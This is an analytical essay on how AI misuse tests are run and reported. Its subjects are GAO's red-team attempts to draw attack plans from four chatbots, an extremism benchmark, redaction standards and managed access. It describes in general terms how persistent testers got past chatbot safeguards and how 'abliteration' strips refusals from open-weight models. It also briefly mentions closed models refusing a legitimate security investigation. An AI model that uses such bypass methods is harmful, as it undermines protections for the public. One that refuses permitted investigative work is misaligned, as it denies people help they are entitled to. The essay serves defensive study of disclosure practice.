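Even if the trials were comparable, four successes in four trials mean the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 100 percent. The upper end is 100 percent because a method that always works would also succeed four times out of four. Raising the lower end to 80 percent would take 17 successes in a row.

GAO's trials were not comparable because they involved four different chatbots and two different tasks. Each task had two successes in two trials, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 100 percent for the success rate. Each chatbot had only one trial, which succeeded, so the interval widens to 2.5 to 100 percent. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a single chatbot's result about how often a similar attempt on it would work.

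GAO's test proves that such an attempt can work, since one success is enough to show that, and most of GAO's conclusions depend only on this. Hassan went further in her response to the report, quoted by FedScoop, describing a terrorist logging on and leaving with a concrete playbook in under 12 hours. GAO's investigators did roughly that, but they were experienced professionals, and the test included no novices.

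### Did the safeguards mostly work?

In a GAO video interview, Walsh described discussing more than 300 prompts that GAO had submitted with one of the companies, which FedScoop did not name in its report of his remarks. The company's representatives said that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals, and a third redirected the user to something less harmful. Walsh responded that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", and that GAO had still obtained the information it wanted.

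The company was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses. OpenAI counted three responses that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was about 0.9 percent.

OpenAI and Walsh can both be right, because OpenAI measured how often individual responses failed, while Walsh measured whether a persistent user eventually got a plan. If each request independently had a 0.9 percent chance of producing a bad answer, a person who sent 325 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. Real requests are not independent, since people learn from refusals, but that would usually help the attacker. A low failure rate per response is therefore not very reassuring unless the company also notices and stops users who keep trying.

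In GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended, IBTimes UK reported. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that the paid US accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. This is a fair reason not to assume that every user would get the same results, but it offers little reassurance about an attacker in the United States who can afford a subscription.

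### The claim that newer models are safer

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI offered the most specific evidence. It gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced the 325 responses, and Astra generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Astra also refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. This fits OpenAI's system card, in which Astra resisted violent prompts much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

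A replay is a weaker test than the original, though, because it can't adapt to the model's answers. GAO's investigators kept going after refusals, and presumably based each new request on the last answer. If Astra refuses the first request, the replay moves on to a second request that was written for a different model. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and GAO did not independently verify the result.

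The replay shows that the specific methods GAO used to get past the old model's safeguards now mostly fail. To find out whether other methods would work, GAO would have to give new investigators the same scenarios and the same 12 hours with Astra. Google said that GAO had tested earlier versions of its models, and SpaceXAI and Anthropic described new protections. Even if true, these statements don't establish whether a determined tester could still get past the safeguards.

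Anthropic objected that it could not verify GAO's findings, though it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system. Readers of the report cannot verify the findings either. They must trust GAO about what the chatbots wrote, and the companies about what their newer models would write now.

### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism graded large numbers of separate answers, whereas GAO spent up to 12 hours on one plan per chatbot. Tech Against Terrorism's July 2026 pilot covered 2,339 graded outputs from 27 models, an average of about 87 per model.

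In the public report on the pilot, the organisation replaced the names of compounds and the details of procedures with general descriptions. Readers could still see what kind of help a model had given and where in an answer the dangerous material had been, but they had to rely on the graders' judgement of whether that material was accurate. Replacing the details this way gives an honest reader much more information than deleting the passage would, while giving an attacker little.

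The October edition was much larger, with 627 requests and 134 ranked models. Only two models passed, both provisionally. If every model received every request once, the benchmark produced 84,018 answers.

The extra requests make the scores more precise. For a model that gives harmful answers about half the time, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way with 87 answers and about 4 points with 627. But a larger sample doesn't correct consistent grading errors, such as mistaking confident nonsense for dangerous instructions.

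More requests can also make a test harder to pass. If a model gave a harmful answer once in every 200 requests and the pass rule allowed none, the model would have about a 65 percent chance of passing a test of 87 requests, but only about a 4 percent chance of passing one of 627. A pass rate therefore means little without the pass rule and the number of requests, and a lower pass rate on a longer test doesn't necessarily mean that models have become worse.

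A model that gave no harmful answers to 627 requests could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 percent on similar requests. The rate could be much higher on other kinds of requests, or with someone as persistent as GAO's investigators.

Precise ranks deserve particular caution. If 134 models are scored from 0 to 100, the average gap between neighbours is at most about three-quarters of a point. That is well below the margin of error for a typical score, so the models ranked 60th and 70th may be equally safe. The difference between the top and bottom models is much more likely to be real.

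### Who benefits when testers name the models?

GAO named the four chatbots it tested and reported that all of them, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, gave out information that could help an attacker. It did not disclose which chatbot went with which plan. MLCommons did almost the reverse in its jailbreak benchmark, publishing each system's overall results but not its results for each hazard.

GAO had a good statistical reason not to print the chatbots' names beside the plans. The chatbots faced different scenarios, with one trial each. If GAO had printed the names, many readers would have concluded that the makers of the two chatbots in the explosives scenario were more reckless than the other two companies, when their chatbots had only been assigned that scenario at random.

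The anonymity is a disadvantage for customers. A school or business choosing between the four products might want to know which company suspended the investigator's account and which apparently did nothing afterwards. Anonymity also weakens the incentive to improve, because a company with slightly better safeguards gets the same bad publicity as the other three. It matters less to legislators, since a law on safety testing would apply to all four companies anyway.

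The case for naming models is stronger for Tech Against Terrorism. Hundreds of requests per model let a tester make broad comparisons fairly, and buyers can use a ranking to choose between models. A ranking also puts pressure on companies that could ignore a general finding. Developers near the bottom lose customers, and some of those losses may be unfair if the ranks are more precise than the data.

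Attackers can also read the ranking and start with the models at the bottom. But they learn very little from knowing that a model did not pass, because 132 of the 134 models did not, and a model picked at random would be one of them more than 98 percent of the time. A list of failures would be valuable to them if only five models had failed. They learn more from the exact order, which could point to the models that comply most readily.

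A sensible compromise would be to name every model but publish broad bands instead of exact ranks. A buyer choosing between two models in the same band would lose almost no useful information, given the margin of error. An attacker would have to search a whole band for the most compliant model, although they could probably find it without any ranking by trying chatbots for an afternoon.

Publishing a model's low rank helps attackers most when the model is open-weight, because fixes don't reach the copies people already have. But the people who offer such models to the public also most need to know the rank, since no developer is watching how the copies are used.

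GAO's security reason for not naming the chatbots should weaken with time. All four companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since the spring, and GAO can name the chatbots while keeping the prompts and recipes secret. Once the companies have withdrawn the tested versions, GAO could reveal which platform was A, B, C or D with little added risk, provided it repeated the warning that one trial each is no basis for a ranking.

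## Which details can be removed while leaving a result that others can judge?

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term "attention hazard" to explain how details that are already public, like many of those GAO withheld, can still do harm in a new report. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and has to find one that is likely to work. A report that points to a few promising ones shortens the search.

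Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" distinguishes an attention hazard from a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. A report on a misuse test can contain all three. A model's instructions for making a weapon are a data hazard, and a description of how testers tricked the model into giving them is an idea hazard. If the report adds that experts thought one plan much more promising than the others, that is an attention hazard, even after an editor has removed every chemical name.

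Bostrom also points out that a defender's own research can produce information that helps an enemy. Misuse tests do this directly. GAO's investigators, for example, ended up with four attack plans that had not existed before.

Withholding a detail is justified only if some would-be attacker lacks it, could use it, and is unlikely to get it soon in some other way, and if the likely harm outweighs what honest readers lose. Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm, but he deliberately leaves aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits. Calling a detail an information hazard is therefore a reason to consider withholding it, but the tester still has to weigh the likely harm against the loss to honest readers.

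Clumsy withholding can also backfire, because an attacker who sees that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In a test report, blacking out one step of an otherwise complete procedure would show an attacker which step to research. Replacing all the specifics with general descriptions, as Tech Against Terrorism did, avoids this.

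### Three replies, and what they depend on

One argument against removing a detail is that determined attackers already have it. NIST accepts that they may have tools that serve them better than an AI model, and that controls on dangerous materials may matter much more than a model's output. The argument is stronger for a trained chemist or a state weapons programme than for a novice, who may not know what to search for, and many uplift tests are about novices. Testers can partly check the argument by giving a competent researcher a day to find the detail with a search engine. If the researcher finds it in ten minutes, the attention hazard is the only remaining reason to withhold it.

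Another reply is that defenders need the detail. This justifies publication only if some defenders would act on the detail and the tester can't reach them privately. A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on the chatbots of four large companies can write to all four. But if the jailbreak works on an open-weight model that thousands of businesses have built into their products, the tester has no list of those businesses, and publication may be the only way to warn them.

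Defenders also need different amounts of detail. NIST advises developers to share threat profiles with the public and with other companies in the supply chain. A threat profile describes who might misuse a model, for what task, and how that would cause harm. A hospital or police force could use a profile to prepare without seeing any prompts.

The third reply is that a developer may never fix a flaw that nobody publishes. This argument holds only if the developer would otherwise neglect the flaw and a fix is possible. Even then, the prospect of publication may be enough to prompt a repair, so a tester can agree on a date with the developer and publish after the flaw is fixed. NIST recommends that developers publish a policy on how researchers should report flaws to the company and to the public, promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow it in good faith, and offer rewards for finding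 flaws. Publication may also push the developer of an open-weight model to make the next version safer.

None of these replies justifies publishing a complete set of working instructions. The developer can fix the model using a private transcript, and other defenders mostly need to know what kind of help the model gave.

### A standard for reporting tests

The 2025 standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* is largely a list of details that readers need and testers can usually publish safely. Its writers, who include researchers from SecureBio and the testing organisation METR, consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, cover chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

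| Category and number of criteria | What the report should contain | Where a dangerous detail could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The attackers and weapons the test concerns; the scores that would show a model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer | The sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the form of the answers; who wrote the answer key; who or what marked the answers, and how far markers agreed | The marking guide |
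| Elicitation (3) | The exact version of the model; the active safeguards; how testers drew out its best performance | Prompts and ways past the safeguards |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best scores; margins of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | The conditions that produced the most dangerous answers |
| Baseline (5) | The people in the comparison group, their scores, time and tools; or the reason for having no such group, and what replaces it | Very few places |
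| Interpretation (5) | The verdict and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements | Unpublished tests behind the verdict |

Some criteria are alternatives, so few tests would need to meet all 28. For example, separate criteria apply to human and automatic markers, and a multiple-choice test needs neither set. If such a test had a human comparison group, 20 criteria would apply to it.

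Each criterion has a minimum requirement and usually some additional ones. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point if it also meets all or most of the additional requirements, and no points otherwise. For sample size, the minimum is to state how many questions the model answered. If testers used only part of a longer test, they must also give its full length and explain how they chose the questions. OpenAI's Astra card would earn the full point for its virology test because it reports using 322 questions, which is the whole set. OpenAI's extremism scores would earn no points if the standard covered extremism, because OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used.

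STREAM treats a report as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. Under this very demanding rule, a report that leaves out how long staff had to consider the results fails, just as one that leaves out the sample size does, though leaving out the sample size is much worse for most readers. Looking at which criteria a report failed is therefore more useful than adding up its points.

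Information that a developer has published elsewhere also doesn't count toward the standard. A company that uses a published benchmark must repeat the human scores in its own report, even if the benchmark's creators have already published them. This makes reports longer, but readers don't have to search several papers.

Five people used a draft of the standard to score two recent model reports, to see whether they reached similar grades, and the wording was then clarified. The published scorecard is a stylised example, so it doesn't show how well any real developer reports its tests. A high score wouldn't prove that a test was good or a model safe. A company could earn full marks by honestly describing a poor test, and readers could then see that it was poor.

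### What to do when a detail is too sensitive to print

STREAM allows heavy redaction of a sample question as long as the reader can still see how complex the task is. Its model example hides the pathogen and the steps of the procedure but keeps the outline of the question. It also gives the length of the missing steps (about 600 words) and the question's difficulty (54th percentile for the test). Readers can therefore tell that the test requires long technical answers and that this question is of typical difficulty.

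If a developer has to leave out a detail altogether, it can give the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The developer then loses no marks. The statement is more useful when it is specific. Readers learn very little from "The institute reviewed our methods", but they could adjust the result if the institute stated that it had read all the questions and found that a tenth concerned methods no attacker would use.

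NIST's draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, are looser. They recommend regular public reports, updated with each major version of a model. They say developers should explain how they decided to release the model and describe its safeguards in as much detail as they can without making the safeguards ineffective. When details are sensitive, the draft lets a developer share them only with national security authorities. It doesn't ask the recipients for a public statement, so readers may never learn that anyone outside the company has seen the details.

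One of NIST's suggestions would partly fix this. Its examples of useful documentation include a summary of who receives information about the developer's risk management and what types of information they get. If a company published that summary, readers would know that a fuller version existed and who had seen it.

NIST issued the text as a second draft for public comment in January 2025, and its guidelines are voluntary. They also have no scoring system, so it would be harder for an outsider to show that a developer had fallen short of them than that it had failed a criterion in STREAM.

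### An invented test in two versions

Suppose a testing group wants to know whether a model could help someone make an improvised explosive. It writes 200 questions, each of which describes a failed procedure and asks why it failed. With its safeguards off, the model answers 120 correctly, or 60 percent. The group could divide its report like this:

| | Public version | Restricted version also contains |
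|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 short-answer questions by five specialists; one example without substances or quantities | All 200 questions |
| Answers | The length and general type of a good answer | The answer key and the model's answers |
| Comparison group | 12 bomb-disposal technicians averaged 45 percent; 30 students with web access averaged 20 percent | Each person's answers, without names |
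| Grading | Two specialists marked every answer without knowing who or what wrote it, and agreed on 94 percent | The marking guide and the disputed answers |
| Result | 60 percent, with a 95 percent margin of 7 points either way | Scores for each of five topics |
| Model | The exact version, with safeguards off | The prompts and software that produced the best score |

The margin comes from a standard formula, in which p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

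margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the model's true rate on questions like these is probably between 53 and 67 percent. That is well above the technicians' average of 45. With only 20 questions, the margin would be about 21 points and the range 39 to 81 percent, so the model might be worse than the technicians. The same headline score supports a worrying conclusion in one case and hardly any conclusion in the other. (The technicians' average has its own margin, which the group should also publish.)

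Readers need the grading method for a similar reason. If the markers wrongly accepted 15 percent of the model's bad answers, a model that answered 53 percent of the questions correctly would score about 60 percent. That error of about seven points is as large as the sampling margin. Readers who know that two specialists marked each answer blind and usually agreed have some reason to think the error is smaller.

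The comparison with the students suggests that the model can provide information they couldn't easily find on the web. The comparison doesn't measure uplift, because no student used the model. Without a comparison group, a reader couldn't tell whether 60 percent was alarming or something a student could match in an afternoon.

The sample size, comparison group and grading method are almost useless to an attacker. But the score suggests that the model might be worth trying, which matters most if it is open-weight.

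Scores by topic would be more useful to an attacker, as would the hazard-by-hazard results for each system that MLCommons withheld. Topic scores are also less useful to everyone else than they look, because with 40 questions per topic, the margin of error around a score of 60 percent is about 15 points. The public therefore loses little if the group withholds them.

The questions and answers are the hardest part to divide between the public and restricted versions. Other specialists could use them to find mistakes in the answer key, but a list of 200 failed procedures with the correct diagnosis of each would also work well as a troubleshooting manual. The group should keep them in the restricted version and let an outside examiner report on their quality.

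### A laboratory trial that published most of its design

Testers can publish much more if they choose safe tasks from the start. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

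Four of the people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of those without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. The uplift ratio, U, was therefore 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have made success much less likely, or it could have more than doubled the chance. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a U of 5 as an example of an uplift that would matter for safety, and that value is well outside the interval.

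A report that said only "no significant difference" would have been true but rather misleading. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also published results that suggest some benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no benefit.

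None of these numbers would help anyone make a weapon. The researchers could also publish the exact criteria for success in each task, because the materials were harmless stand-ins. The cells carried no human pathogens, the virus was a type that doesn't cause disease, and the DNA, virus and RNA tasks did not form a single path to anything dangerous. Most reports on misuse tests can't be so open, because the testers asked about the actual danger rather than a harmless stand-in.

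With this approach, the result applies only indirectly to a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into one continuous project. The models also date from mid-2025, more than a year before Astra, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

The paper includes several details that its writers might have preferred to leave out. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original figure. Four people in the web-only group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The main analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. These facts matter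 to anyone judging the trial, and STREAM's provisional advice on uplift studies is to report problems of this kind.

An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board, and one of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. A board like this is a sensible safeguard against publishing something dangerous, but this one gave an industry funder a say in whether a result about its members' products was published. Hong and colleagues disclose this, so readers can take it into account.

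The trial's plan, statistical analysis plan, analysis code and randomisation program are public. The researchers also collected chat logs throughout the trial, but the paper's statements on data and code don't list them or explain their absence. There could be good reasons to withhold the logs, since they might identify participants and they record eight weeks of laboratory advice from models running without their usual safety filters.

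However, the logs could help explain what limited the uplift. Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and that 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. If the models' errors were the main obstacle, better models might produce much more uplift, but better training might do the same with the old models if participants mostly asked poor questions. Outside researchers with vetted access to the logs could investigate which problem mattered more.

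### Why testers keep questions secret

Testers often keep even harmless questions secret to prevent data contamination, in which a model trains on the questions and memorises the answers. Suppose a model could answer 40 percent of 200 questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 60. It would get those 60 right, plus 56 of the other 140, and its score of 58 percent would make it look much more capable than it was.

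Published questions can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer could train its model to refuse the exact prompts in a public test of safeguards, and the model would then pass while still answering slightly different requests. NIST advises developers to avoid overlap between training data and test data, and to measure any that remains. Measuring matters because a developer may not know everything in its training data.

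STREAM acknowledges that even a very detailed report may not allow others to repeat a test if the questions, the tested version of the model or the software around it are private. Keeping the questions secret can also hide mistakes. On some public biology benchmarks, models' scores have levelled off well below 100 percent, which suggests that part of the answer key is wrong. When a test is secret, outsiders can't look for such errors and have to rely on its owner to find them.

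To judge a result, readers also need a description of any changes to the test. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

Two organisations that hold the same secret questions can still check each other's results. OpenAI and SecureBio got similar scores for Astra on the virology questions, which is good evidence that neither made a large mistake in running the test. However, both would have inherited any error in the answer key, so the similar scores are not evidence that the questions were good.

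A tester can also split a set of harmless questions at random, publishing 100 and keeping 200 secret. If a later model scores 75 percent on the public questions and 60 percent on the secret ones, the 15-point gap exceeds the 95 percent margin of error of about 11 points, so the model has probably been exposed to the public questions. Outsiders can check the public questions for mistakes and use them to roughly judge the quality of the secret ones.

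A report should give the reason for keeping its questions secret, because the reason determines whether they can be published later. If the tester is only worried about contamination, it can publish the whole set when it retires the test, and outsiders can then check the old results. A question that would teach someone to make a weapon is just as dangerous after the test is retired, so it can't be released this way.

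## How does a restricted version reach the people who need it?

A restricted version is useful only if it reaches the people who need it. In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended restricted versions of two influenza papers before anyone had worked out how to deliver them. The board dropped the idea less than four months later.

### The H5N1 papers

Laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. US officials promised a system for giving the omitted details to scientists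 and health officials with a legitimate need. *Science* said its decision would depend heavily on seeing a written plan for that system.

The system for sharing the restricted details was never set up. Influenza laboratories and health ministries in many countries wanted the details because they could use the mutations to watch for dangerous strains. Somebody would have had to decide which of them qualified, keep the text safe and take responsibility for any leaks. There were also legal obstacles. US export rules largely exempt research that scientists are free to publish, so restricting the details could have meant that scientists needed a licence to show them to a foreigner. If a federal agency held a copy, it might have had to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent *Science* his revised paper.

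In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that nobody could set up restricted access quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay. On 30 March the advisory board changed its position and backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published by the end of June.

The missing system was only one reason for the reversal. Both researchers had revised their papers, and Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than many people had assumed. The government had also just issued a new policy for overseeing such research. Kawaoka's paper would probably have appeared in full anyway, since no board member voted against it. The vote on Fouchier's paper was closer, and four members changing sides would have reversed the result. By then the board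 had no reliable way to get the full text to scientists who could use it, so members had to choose between publishing the details to everyone and withholding them from those scientists too. It is plausible that a few would have chosen a redacted paper if there had been a reliable way to share the full version.

### The IBBIS arrangement

A team led by Microsoft had its access system ready when it published. The team had tested the software that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences. It used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of toxins such as ricin in ways that might preserve their function, and the software missed many of the rewritten versions. Virtually all of the first potentially harmful sequences got past the screening at four companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. When the researchers took a draft to a workshop in October 2023,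 an official from the National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. They worked in confidence for two years and published in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

The team first had to decide what was sensitive, so it consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. James Diggans, one of the study's authors, told a workshop at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that the field needs more formal norms for drawing this line.

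*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels, each with specific types of data, by how much training on the data would add to a model's dangerous abilities. AI testers could agree on a similar list for prompts, answers and bypass techniques before a test begins. Agreeing beforehand would make it harder for people to base the decision on whom the findings embarrass.

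Microsoft's team sorted its data and code into several tiers by hazard. The left-hand columns below give Microsoft's examples, and the last column suggests rough equivalents for a chatbot test.

| Hazard | In the IBBIS arrangement | In a chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Summaries | A general account of the methods |
| Higher | Sensitive technical data | Prompts and the model's answers |
| Highest | Critical software pipelines | Software that finds new jailbreaks by itself |

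Microsoft doesn't explain why software ranks above data, but the order makes sense. Defenders can learn to catch the fixed set of sequences in the data, but someone with the software can make new ones. A program that finds jailbreaks is more dangerous than a single jailbreak for the same reason.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to the material. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Those it approves must sign an agreement tailored to their case, which includes a promise not to disclose the material, before they receive anything. The arrangement provides for lifting the restrictions when the risk subsides and for handing the material to another trusted organisation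 if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme indefinitely.

IBBIS thus has an answer to most of the practical questions that caused the H5N1 plan to fail, but Microsoft's account doesn't show whether those answers work. It gives no figures for applications, refusals or waiting times, and a committee that turned away almost everyone would also fit its description. IBBIS also has a conflict of interest, because it decides who may check the study in the *Science* paper, which Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS helped to write. IBBIS could ease this concern by publishing the number of refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the organisation.

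The same team has since used the arrangement again. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether four screening programs could still catch the rewritten sequences after the team had cut them into short pieces. Anyone who wants the supplementary data, which include the pieces themselves, must apply through IBBIS. The public paper gives the number of sequences (5,505 of concern and 1,036 harmless ones for comparison) and reports each program's score from −1 to 1, where 1 means that it sorted every sequence correctly. For pieces 50 DNA letters long, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. This shows DNA companies that their choice of software matters, but they can't tell from the paper which program to choose because it identifies the programs only by number.

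### Checking readers and protecting copies

No committee can make vetting fully reliable. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle dangerous biology questions, recommends that verified scientists get answers that models refuse to give other people. It also lists the difficulties: people share credentials, impostors fake them, and institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff. Identity is also much easier to verify than intent.

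The same problems arise with a restricted test report. A tester can confirm an applicant's job by calling the employer on a number the applicant didn't supply, and can ask the applicant for a supervisor who will vouch for them. Neither check would reveal that a chemist with a real job had bad intentions, so the tester needs to limit how much information any one reader could take away.

Asking what people need helps more here than asking who they are. A statistician checking the grading needs the marking guide and a sample of answers, but not the jailbreak. An engineer repairing a filter needs the jailbreak and perhaps one of the answers it produced. If both get the entire file because they passed the same background check, the tester has taken an unnecessary risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats,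 ties access to the level of risk and points out that managed access also makes it possible to oversee use. For example, a tester can log who opened which file and ask questions if the statistician starts opening files that contain recipes.

Contracts deter careless readers from sharing a file, but they can't undo a leak once the file is online. Statistical agencies reduce the risk of leaks partly by not handing out copies. In the US government's research data centres, approved researchers analyse confidential records in a secure environment, and staff check the results before the researchers take them out. A testing group could let outsiders read transcripts in the same way. Developers who have to replay the prompts need their own copies, and the testing group can make small changes to each copy to help trace a leak.

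The contract should also protect the reader. If it forbids any mention of the material, a reviewer who finds that a third of the answer key is wrong can't tell anybody. A tester can reasonably ask to remove dangerous details from the reviewer's draft, but it shouldn't be able to remove the conclusion.

Few testing groups could afford what Microsoft set up. In CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, said its benchmark cost $500. Nobody will endow a permanent archive for a $500 test, so small groups would need to share one. The shared archive would have to hold less if each restricted item had a date on which someone releases it, renews the restriction or destroys the file.

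### Time to repair

Much of the sensitive material in a misuse test concerns weaknesses that a developer might fix, and computer security has a well-tested procedure for these called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes it after the maker has repaired it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to make the repair. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway.

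The fixed deadline keeps pressure on the company to repair the flaw. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affected and when the deadline would expire. AI testers could easily do the same. A notice such as "We have reported a serious weakness in this chatbot and will publish on 1 March" would give attackers almost nothing they could use, and customers would know to ask the company about the weakness.

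Microsoft's team borrowed its method from computer security. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how the team spent ten months developing repairs for the screening software with DNA-synthesis companies and others, and delayed publication until the repairs were in wide use.

The procedure suits a hosted chatbot well, since one repair covers every user. However, a repair to a model is often less definite than a repair to ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty lines of code. Blocking a jailbreak may block only its exact wording, so the tester should keep some examples back. Suppose the tester has 50 prompts that work, sends 30 to the developer and keeps 20. If the repaired model resists 29 of the 30 but only 8 of the 20, the repair mostly covers the prompts the developer saw, and publishing the general technique would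 still be dangerous.

With an open-weight model, a 90-day delay gives honest users time to install a safer version but doesn't change the copy an attacker already has. Keeping a jailbreak secret also protects less, because an attacker may not need one. CBS News describes "abliteration", in which someone finds the patterns inside a model that make it refuse and cancels them. Free tools do this to a small model in minutes. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark before abliteration and about 3 after. Testers can therefore be more relaxed about publishing how they got past an open-weight model's refusals, unless the same method also works on hosted models, but the dangerous answers remain just as sensitive.

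The DNA study is a useful precedent because many AI protein-design tools are open source, and nobody could have recalled them. The team instead repaired the screening software that checks for dangerous designs before the DNA is made, which relatively few companies run. For an open-weight model, too, a private warning may be most useful to someone other than the model's maker. If a model gives good advice on obtaining a controlled chemical, for instance, the people who sell the chemical or license its sale could act on a warning.

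Websites that distribute models could also receive the restricted version. Hugging Face, the largest of them according to Tech Against Terrorism, hosted more than 29,000 repositories in late September that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to ban models stripped of their safeguards. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objected that some of the group's recommendations are incompatible with open research, and that stripped models have good uses. His company had used Chinese open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, after closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help. That is a fair argument against a blanket ban, but not against a private warning about a single model, which the host could assess before deciding what to do. The warning would have to be quick, because stripped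 versions of popular models appear online less than three days after release, according to the benchmark report.

### What the tested companies received

In its October letter to GAO, Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Scripps News quotes the letter but does not quote a reply.

OpenAI was apparently better informed, since it reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model. It is unclear whether GAO supplied those requests or OpenAI found them in its own records. If one company could study its failures and another couldn't, the difference also matters to the public, because people still use both products.

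GAO could probably have met Anthropic's request without sending any dangerous text. A hosted chatbot runs on the company's servers, so the company may still have the conversations. The tester can then send just the account name and the dates, which avoids creating another copy of the prompts. This works only if the tester contacts the company before it deletes its records. It doesn't work for open-weight models that testers run on their own machines, because the tester has the only transcript.

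GAO had good reason to keep the test secret while it was running, because the companies could have treated its accounts differently if they had been warned. That reason ended with the test in the spring. The public didn't see the report until November, which left enough time for two 90-day repair periods. The month between the report's date and its release probably had little to do with repairs, because GAO lets the members of Congress who request a report hold it back for up to 30 days.

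Tech Against Terrorism gave companies much less time. According to CBS News, the organisation sent its findings to the companies named in its October benchmark on 8 October and invited comment. It published the benchmark the next day. One day is enough to spot a factual error or write a statement, but hardly enough to repair a model and test the repair. The short notice did less harm than it might have, because the rankings contained no working jailbreaks and many of the weaknesses were in open-weight models that nobody could repair anyway. The case for more notice is stronger for developers of hosted models, particularly if the findings include a complete answer on a mass-casualty subject.

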